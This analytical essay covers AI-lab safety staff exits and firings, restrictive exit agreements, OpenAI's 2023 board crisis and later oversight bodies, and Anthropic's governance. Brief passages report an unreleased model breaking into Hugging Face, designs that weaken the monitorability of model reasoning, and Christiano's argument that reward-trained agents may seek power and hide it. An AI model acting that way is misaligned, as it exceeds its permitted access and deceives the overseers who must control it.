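The best-known count of the losses is still Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI in August 2024. He made the tally himself, four months after leaving his governance job at the company, where he still had friends. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists ten people who had left, including Schulman, Sutskever and Leike. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders and two researchers whom OpenAI had fired that spring gives 14, the number Kokotajlo's estimate implies, although he may have had a somewhat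 different list in mind.

Kokotajlo's estimate seems credible as a measure of how many of the original group stayed. It is a weaker measure of how much safety work OpenAI was doing, because it leaves out people working on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo also said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but gave no competing number.

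Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak to the reasons for every resignation, but he suspected that many people shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it. Schulman, however, wrote that he was leaving because he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. He may have been tactful, but he was leaving for a competitor and had little need to praise his old bosses. At least his departure, then, fits poorly with the theory of a mass protest.

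Tworek, a capabilities researcher at OpenAI, reportedly had a complaint much like Leike's. He led the company's work on models' reasoning, which had produced some of its most valuable products, and left in January 2026 after seven years. According to people close to him whom Briefly cites, OpenAI's leaders had refused his appeals for more staff and computing power, and the dispute ended in a standoff with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Competition for chips was severe enough to drive out a successful capabilities researcher, so a safety team that was denied them wasn't necessarily denied them because it worked on safety.

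### The first dismissals over leaks

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that OpenAI accused both of leaking confidential information. The Information also reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn. Silicon UK wrote that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

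Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shared a document about safety and security planning with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent board members a memo arguing that the company was badly protected against foreign spies, and he said OpenAI told him this memo was a major reason for firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. The blogger thezvi repeated the details in *OpenAI #8*, cautioning that they were true "at least according to Leopold".

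Researchers routinely ask colleagues elsewhere to comment on drafts, which can violate the common company rule against sharing internal plans. A company that tolerates the practice but keeps the rule can fire almost any well-connected researcher for a real violation, and outsiders cannot tell why it chose that researcher.

### Agreements that restricted criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. The exit documents said that OpenAI could cancel equity employees had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

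When journalists revealed the terms, Altman confirmed that the documents had included a provision on "potential equity cancellation". He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticize it, unless the promise was mutual.

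The agreements make OpenAI's earlier departures much harder to interpret. Someone who left quietly in 2022 or 2023 may have been content, or may have stood to lose a few million dollars by speaking out. Public protest seems to have become more common after May 2024, but some of that increase would have happened even if nothing inside the company had changed, because people could now talk.

OpenAI's leaders could have sincerely feared a catastrophe and still used these agreements, though critics sometimes suggest otherwise. A chief executive who thought AI might kill everyone would have good reason to want warnings from former staff to reach the public, but he would also run a company with trade secrets, investors and lawyers who copy standard clauses into contracts. The belief evidently didn't lead anyone senior to read the exit documents with safety researchers in mind.

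In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about AI's risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details about those concerns. The criticism was fair, but the agreements they were objecting to covered those details.

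The law did not help them much, because whistleblower rules mostly protect people who report something they believe to be illegal, and no law prohibited building superintelligence carelessly. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with power to act on it. Private evaluators such as METR are not authorities under that law, and the next dispute centered on contact with METR.

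Staff also faced restrictions beyond formal agreements. Miles Brundage, who resigned in October 2024, wrote that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He also said he left because people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry "as hype", a problem he would have had at any AI company. Kokotajlo had similarly described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what it published.

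### Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential information to an outside safety group. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

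All three had spent years on AI safety. Korbak had come from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can detect dangerous intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Wang co-led the program that prepares safety cases and coined the term "pacing," which Amodei and the petitioners later used.

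Two of them had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August.

A week after the dismissals became public, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory bodies. They answered the accusations they knew of.

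| Person | Reason for the dismissal, as far as anyone has reported it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they stood while the company was still writing them |
| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |
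| Balesni | No specific accusation has come out | He worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, with the knowledge of board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared |

Korbak and colleagues also denied two rumors that were apparently circulating at OpenAI. On September 1, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models that might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that they weren't its source and didn't know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their own attempt to get several companies to limit such designs. They called the other rumor, about a "shared board-level memo", a mistaken assumption and said that nobody had raised it with them before they lost their jobs.

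OpenAI responded on October 9 in a note from its research leaders, which Welborn (2026) reproduces in part in *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*. The company said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson had also described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

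OpenAI has not said which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled, who received it, or whether it did any harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked about the policies and how it protects employees who raise concerns. The article also found no report of an outside review. On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still presented the case as a dispute between two accounts.

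Some of the disagreement would be easy to settle. IT departments keep records of requests, so someone could check whether Wang asked for her access to be removed. Korbak's messages to METR exist, and so presumably does whatever guidance OpenAI had given him by then. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the three addressed their letter, could appoint someone independent to read this material without publishing any of it. The committee would then know whether the company had fired people for breaking a clear rule, for breaking a rule that nobody had written down yet, or for something else.

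Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI fired the three employees for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a corporation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the stated reasons were pretexts, which OpenAI has repeatedly denied. All three had posted publicly in September in favor of a slower pace or about safety concerns, but this is weak evidence for their claim. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition and Altman himself had endorsed Amodei's plan, so a wish to punish support for pacing would not explain why OpenAI chose these three. They stood out because they handled sensitive information and at least two of them regularly spoke to outsiders as part of their work.

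Another explanation fits both accounts fairly well. After an embarrassing leak, a company will usually search widely for the person responsible. The search could miss the leaker but find irregularities in the conduct of several people whose jobs involved outside contacts. Executives who were already nervous about those contacts might treat the irregularities more severely than a salesperson's mistake. Nobody has confirmed that this happened. If it did, the three could have broken OpenAI's policies while behaving as safety researchers there always had.

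The fired researchers and the company agree about nearly everything else. The letter asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedded outside assessors, keep its models monitorable, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. An OpenAI research leader endorsed all of these recommendations in an internal memo, Bot Mutiny reported. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors in the pilot the company described in November.

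People on both sides of this conflict agreed about the danger and the remedies, but it still ended with a security guard walking Korbak out of the building. Their agreement did not settle who should decide what an outside evaluator is told. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by giving staff written rules for contact with outside evaluators, which Korbak and colleagues also asked for in their letter.

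### Robinson's argument about trial and error

David Robinson, who ran OpenAI's safety transparency team, resigned at about the same time. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). His main argument was that a company that makes its technology safe by trial and error guarantees periodic failures, because it learns by making errors.

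The arithmetic supports him. If each major release has a 5% chance of a serious failure, a number chosen only for illustration, then the chance of at least one failure over 20 releases is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and a company that releases models more often gets there sooner. Learning from each failure should lower the chance of the next one, but more capable models bring new ways to fail, so the 5% might not fall.

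OpenAI's leaders adopted this method because they decided years ago that the safest course was to put AI into many people's hands early, so that society could adjust and users could expose its flaws while these were still minor. The strategy has some merit. Engineers learned a great deal about misuse from early chatbots that they probably couldn't have learned in a laboratory, and most of the failures did little harm. The case for the strategy depends on whether failures remain minor as models improve. In the Hugging Face incident, a model that OpenAI had not yet released broke into another company, which suggests that the harm is growing and that some of it falls on people who never agreed to take part.

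Robinson's argument also explains how a safety team could have money and respect but little influence. Executives who rely on trial and error most need safety staff after something goes wrong, to find the cause and write the fix. A team that wants to prevent the first failure has to ask for a delay based on a prediction, which these executives consider less reliable than experience.

### Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic

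Mrinank Sharma led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards against misuse. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no decision that he objected to, so the letter is weak evidence of how Anthropic treated his team. He may have resigned because the company overruled its safety staff, or because he no longer wanted the job.

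In the same week, a researcher quit OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, fearing that the company could use them to manipulate people. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow AI erotica. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The exits at the two companies had little in common, although *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presents them as a single story about safety researchers walking away. The disagreements at OpenAI were over advertising and erotica, which are matters for an ethics team, not catastrophic risks.

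Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, caused more trouble for Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said he was leaving the industry, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, not on safety. His exit therefore doesn't count as a loss to Anthropic's safety teams, although some people have treated it as one. His argument wasn't about how Anthropic treated those teams either. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster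 if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should make such a decision alone.

The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they weren't clearly on track to get one.

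Two people at the same company, with nearly the same beliefs about the risk, thus made opposite choices. Hubinger presumably saw unsolved alignment as a reason to stay and work on it. Hirschman's point about harms that nobody can escape applies almost exactly, including its uncomfortable implication that this reasoning would justify staying however bad things became. A researcher who relies on this reasoning should decide in advance what would change their mind, such as a release over the safety team's written objection.

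Hubinger stayed on as head of alignment research while saying publicly in his post that his employer had no plan for the central problem. The fact that safety experts stay at a company therefore doesn't show that it is safe, although people sometimes argue that they would leave a dangerous one.

Amodei answered this kind of criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published four days after Coxon resigned. He accepted much of the criticism but left the slowdown to agreements among companies and governments. Coxon would presumably reply that these agreements don't exist yet, so they are little use to an employee who thinks the pace is reckless now. Whether the resignation affected Amodei is unclear, because he had probably been working on the essay already.

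### Speech and job security

Hubinger could keep leading his team after saying that his employer's product might kill everyone. A head of safety at a car or drug company probably could not do the same. The beliefs of Amodei, the chief executive, probably explain much of the difference. He has said similar things for years, including in his essays, so firing Hubinger for agreeing with him would be hard to justify.

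At OpenAI, too, employees could state general fears without obvious consequences. The 394 who signed the petition wanted to slow the company's main business, and OpenAI's leaders agreed with much of it. When OpenAI dismissed people or restricted what they published, the dispute was usually over something more specific, such as a planning document, a memo or a technical design.

This suggests that a leader's belief protects speech about AI's danger in general much better than speech about the company's own models and decisions. Unfortunately, the specific information is more useful. A regulator could do a lot with the results of a test that the company ignored, but not much with a researcher's 10% estimate. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google, whose leaders had not built their reputations on fearing AI, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, which Google was building. It isn't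 clear that OpenAI's safety staff have had more freedom than she did to make specific criticisms.

This conclusion calls for caution. Hubinger is senior and would be hard to replace, so a junior researcher who posted the same thing might be treated differently. Anthropic also tolerated his admission that it had no plan, which was more pointed than a general warning. Finally, specific information is more dangerous to release. A company has legitimate reasons to keep its security weaknesses secret, and some details of how a model escaped would help someone repeat the escape.

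In about two and a half years, OpenAI fired five people with some connection to catastrophic-risk work: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The dismissals show that safety staff can lose their jobs even under a leader who believes in catastrophic AI risk. It is unclear whether they are more likely than other staff to be fired, because nobody has published how many people OpenAI employed in such work over that period or how often it fired other researchers for mishandling information.

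### Who these companies hire

Leaders who fear catastrophe may also hire people who are unusually likely to quit. If a company recruits by talking about extinction, some employees will probably take the risk more seriously than its executives do. Amodei has described recruits who chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Someone who turned down a higher offer for that reason has already given up money on principle, and will notice when the practices change.

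If leaders who worry about catastrophic risk attract more researchers who join for the mission, the number of resignations on principle is a biased measure of how well companies treat their safety staff. For example, two developers might break the same safety commitment. At the one with a worried founder, 40% of researchers joined for the mission, and at the other 5% did. If a tenth of these people resigned over the broken promise and nobody else did, the first company would lose 4% of its researchers and the second 0.5%, an eightfold difference in resignation rates for the same behavior.

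Coxon's case fits this, since Coxon was a pretraining researcher at Anthropic who apparently cared enough about the risk to leave the industry over it. But selection can't be the whole explanation. Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter that also began when a company hired "idealistic workers" and asked them to build safeguards. Those companies' leaders mostly did not talk about extinction, so any firm that sets up an internal watchdog may attract people who will object loudly when the firm ignores them.

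Selection could still help a safety team in one respect. A chief executive who knows that a tenth of the best researchers would leave over a broken promise has a practical reason to keep it, even when fear of catastrophe isn't enough. This works only if the threat is believable and the researchers know about the promise in time. It works less well once the most principled people have left, and it fails if the company can replace departing researchers within a few months.

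## Conflicts over who controls the company

Staff who can credibly threaten to leave have influence over their chief executive, but they can also use it to protect him. In November 2023, almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and the board gave in about five days after the firing. Several founders of AI companies have hoped to write their concern about catastrophe into the company's legal structure, so that the concern would survive investor pressure, a sale or a change of mind. OpenAI had done this more thoroughly than almost any other company, but its board still could not remove the chief executive when the staff opposed it.

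### What OpenAI's directors could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the commercial subsidiary that made ChatGPT. The directors had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit everyone and no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Any four of them could fire the chief executive.

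Unilever set a precedent when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Fried told the magazine that the arrangement was "ill-considered" because the directors could do Unilever any amount of damage and it couldn't easily remove them. Someone who fears human extinction might want directors to have that freedom. But in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the independent board's objections, so even these directors had less power than Fried's description suggests.

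### Five days in November

- **Friday, November 17.** Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. Their statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening.
- **The weekend.** Investors and OpenAI's own executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own.
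- **Monday, November 20.** Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed their letter.
- **Tuesday, November 21.** The board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

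Altman did not get his own board seat back until March 2024, after an outside investigation.

Although the directors had nearly complete formal authority and no investor had a vote, by Monday the board had almost no real authority. The directors lost because they could replace the chief executive but not the staff, and because OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers. Employees also had money at stake, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive without Altman.

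Even a director who cared only about catastrophe might have given in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe was 10% under Altman, 6% under a new chief executive whose staff stayed, and 15% if the staff took their work to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would supervise them. If d is the chance of that exodus, firing Altman leaves a risk of

15d + 6(1 − d) = 6 + 9d percent

which is below 10% only if d is below 44%. On Friday the directors could reasonably have put d well under that. By Monday it was probably far above. The employees' letter worked on the directors much as fear of a rival works on a chief executive who is considering a pause.

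In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that letting OpenAI collapse would betray its mission, and Toner answering that it could be consistent with the mission. The directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival, so it is unfair to treat the remark as proof of fanaticism, as people have done. The better objection is that destroying OpenAI would not have destroyed what its researchers knew, and Microsoft had already offered to hire them.

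### Whether the firing was about safety

The board's statement did not mention safety. The directors have since explained themselves more fully, partly under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

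Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said in a deposition that he sent it only to the independent directors because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

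The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for the new board and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the firing followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

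This rules out the popular story that the directors had discovered a terrifying new model, but not much else, although Altman's defenders often treat it as settling the matter. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey gave an example in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved one.

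A director can be alarmed by this without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous, because the board would have no way of knowing whether the next model was. Even if WilmerHale is right that no unsafe product prompted the firing, safety could still be a large part of why the directors cared so much about candor. Sutskever drew a similar connection at the trial, where he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to a Reuters story carried by 97.9 WEVE. But some of his complaints, such as executives being set against each other, were about problems that any company could have.

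The directors' behavior that weekend is better evidence of their motives than their statement. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining board members met Anthropic to discuss merging the two companies, as Republic World reported. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever had earlier recalled Anthropic showing "excitement" about the idea at first. The merger did not happen, but directors worried only about a dishonest manager would have had little reason to consider merging with a company founded by people who had left OpenAI to concentrate on safety.

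Sutskever now runs a competitor to OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness. But his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he had nothing obvious to gain by calling the company's chief executive a liar. He also regrets his part in the firing and says he signed the employees' letter to save the company.

### What the lawsuit decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, argued that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In May 2026, the jury rejected every claim because he had sued too late, without deciding whether he was right, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

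The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". According to The American Bazaar, the cutoff dates for the claims all fall in 2021 or 2022. The verdict therefore has no bearing on whether the directors were justified in November 2023. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Unless the appeal revives the case, the testimony will be its main legacy.

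### What the conflict did to safety staff

The Superalignment team lost its most powerful ally when Sutskever stopped coming in to work. The failed attempt to remove Altman probably hastened the team's closure six months later, but it was probably not the only cause, because the team may already have been short of computing power.

Both of the team's leaders had sided against the directors. Jan Leike publicly called on them to resign, and Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to fire Altman. The two may have thought that a ruined OpenAI could do nothing for safety. But Leike and the rest of the staff also had very little information about the firing, because the directors never explained what Altman had done.

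If the directors had shared their evidence beforehand, Altman would probably have heard about it and organized his supporters. But because they kept it secret, even safety researchers had no reason to trust them over a chief executive whom most of the staff liked. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A more experienced board might have prepared a detailed public explanation, found a successor who wanted the job, and secured some assurance from Microsoft, although approaching Microsoft would have risked a leak.

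In a 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that self-governance can't reliably withstand profit incentives, and they asked governments to regulate. One failure doesn't prove this, but it does show that the right to fire the chief executive is a crude way to protect a safety team, since directors can use it perhaps once and only by putting the whole company at risk.

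### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI next gave a few directors a narrower power by creating the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after closing the Superalignment team. The committee did no research and could only make recommendations to the full board, although *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presented it as replacing the team and doing the same job. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman was one of its four original members, with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so he was helping to assess the company he ran.

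Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the change, obtained safety commitments before accepting it. The Foundation also kept the safety committee, which can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

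The committee's position is stronger in some ways than that of the 2023 directors. Holding a model back for a month would affect employees much less than losing their chief executive, and it's hard to imagine 700 of them resigning over it. State officials can also enforce the commitments regardless of any staff petition. But the committee's position is weakened because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter does not, though he can attend as an observer. If the committee blocked an important model, it would need the support of colleagues who are also responsible for the company's finances.

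The committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach. No veto by the committee is publicly known.

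The absence of a veto is hard to interpret. Staff who expect the committee to refuse a weak safety case might delay the launch themselves, leaving it nothing to refuse. A committee that approved everything would have the same public record. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often the committee has asked for more tests, attached conditions or postponed a launch. Bank and drug regulators leave records of such actions, which reveal far more than a count of refusals.

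The committee also depends on what OpenAI's staff tell it, which is the problem the 2023 directors complained about. Its members have other jobs and can't inspect training runs themselves. Safety staff evidently think they can appeal to it, since the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 addressed their letter to it.

### Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) shows how outsiders saw the choice.

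Christiano's own announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), was unusually blunt for a new director. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the risk to grow. He warned that the figures were his personal judgment and didn't come from a model.

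Christiano gave two main reasons. First, AI systems might take over AI research within several months to several years, and capabilities could then improve extremely fast. Second, developers train their agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

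The committee's best-known power, its veto over releasing a model, addresses these fears only indirectly, because both dangers can arise before release. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a veto could not have prevented the attack. An AI system can also speed up research inside OpenAI without ever reaching customers. The committee can oversee safety practices more generally. For someone with Christiano's beliefs, the most important power to have is probably the power to stop a training run against the executives' wishes, and it is unclear whether the committee has it.

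Appointing Christiano is moderately good evidence that OpenAI's leaders want serious oversight, because he could embarrass the company badly by resigning, and it had plenty of safer candidates if it wanted a quiet committee. The appointment could also be a clever response to bad publicity, since the incidents had already prompted questions about OpenAI's safety procedures and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest the day before. Christiano said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Very little of the committee's work is visible from outside, so nobody can say much about it by that standard yet.

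### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried for years to get a structure like OpenAI's but failed. They sold the company to Google in 2014 and negotiated for an ethics board as part of the deal. Soon afterward they began asking for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted, among other options, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring.

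The founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google forgave a debt of about £1.1 billion. The founders could have resigned, but rebuilding the company elsewhere would have required a backer with comparable computing power and fewer demands, and very few existed. Google also had an ordinary reason to refuse. It had paid for the research for seven years and wanted to use it.

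DeepMind's founders wanted legal independence because of the risk, and their failure to get it is a fairly clear case of an owner overruling leaders with sincere beliefs. But it's hard to identify any harm to their safety staff. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both, which left a worried founder running more of Google's AI work than before. The staff's protection now depends on Hassabis's influence with Google's executives. If he left or lost an argument, they would have no separate board to turn to, though having such a board in 2023 didn't help OpenAI's safety staff.

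### How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought that was not enough. In describing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders could hold a director accountable for ignoring safety, and they might approve of it.

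The Trust is meant to supply that accountability. It has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who choose their own successors. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. They influence a model release only through the directors they pick and the advice they give.

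In practice, the Trust did not always hold the board majority it was entitled to. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held the seven board seats in early October 2026. Shareholders had elected three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Trust was entitled to four seats but had filled only three, because one of its directors had resigned in May and the trustees hadn't replaced him. This left the board evenly split between the two groups for several months, and the chief executive could break a tie.

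It is harder to establish who can change the Trust. Converting its special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shareholder. But loops noted that the agreement governing the Trust was not public, and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Anthropic had said early on that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. Critics had complained for years that outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be, or whether the Trust could do anything that major shareholders disliked.

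### What the share offering left in place

In September 2026, two months before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result is in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus of October 26, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock.

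| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the co-founders | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including those for directors the Trust doesn't choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
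| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The Trust kept its majority of Anthropic's board, and public investors got almost no power. A hostile buyer could not take over Anthropic the way Musk took over Twitter, whose ethics team lost its protection as soon as the company changed hands. Selling more stock doesn't dilute the co-founders' share, which keeps its votes even if they give away nearly all their other stock. If a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

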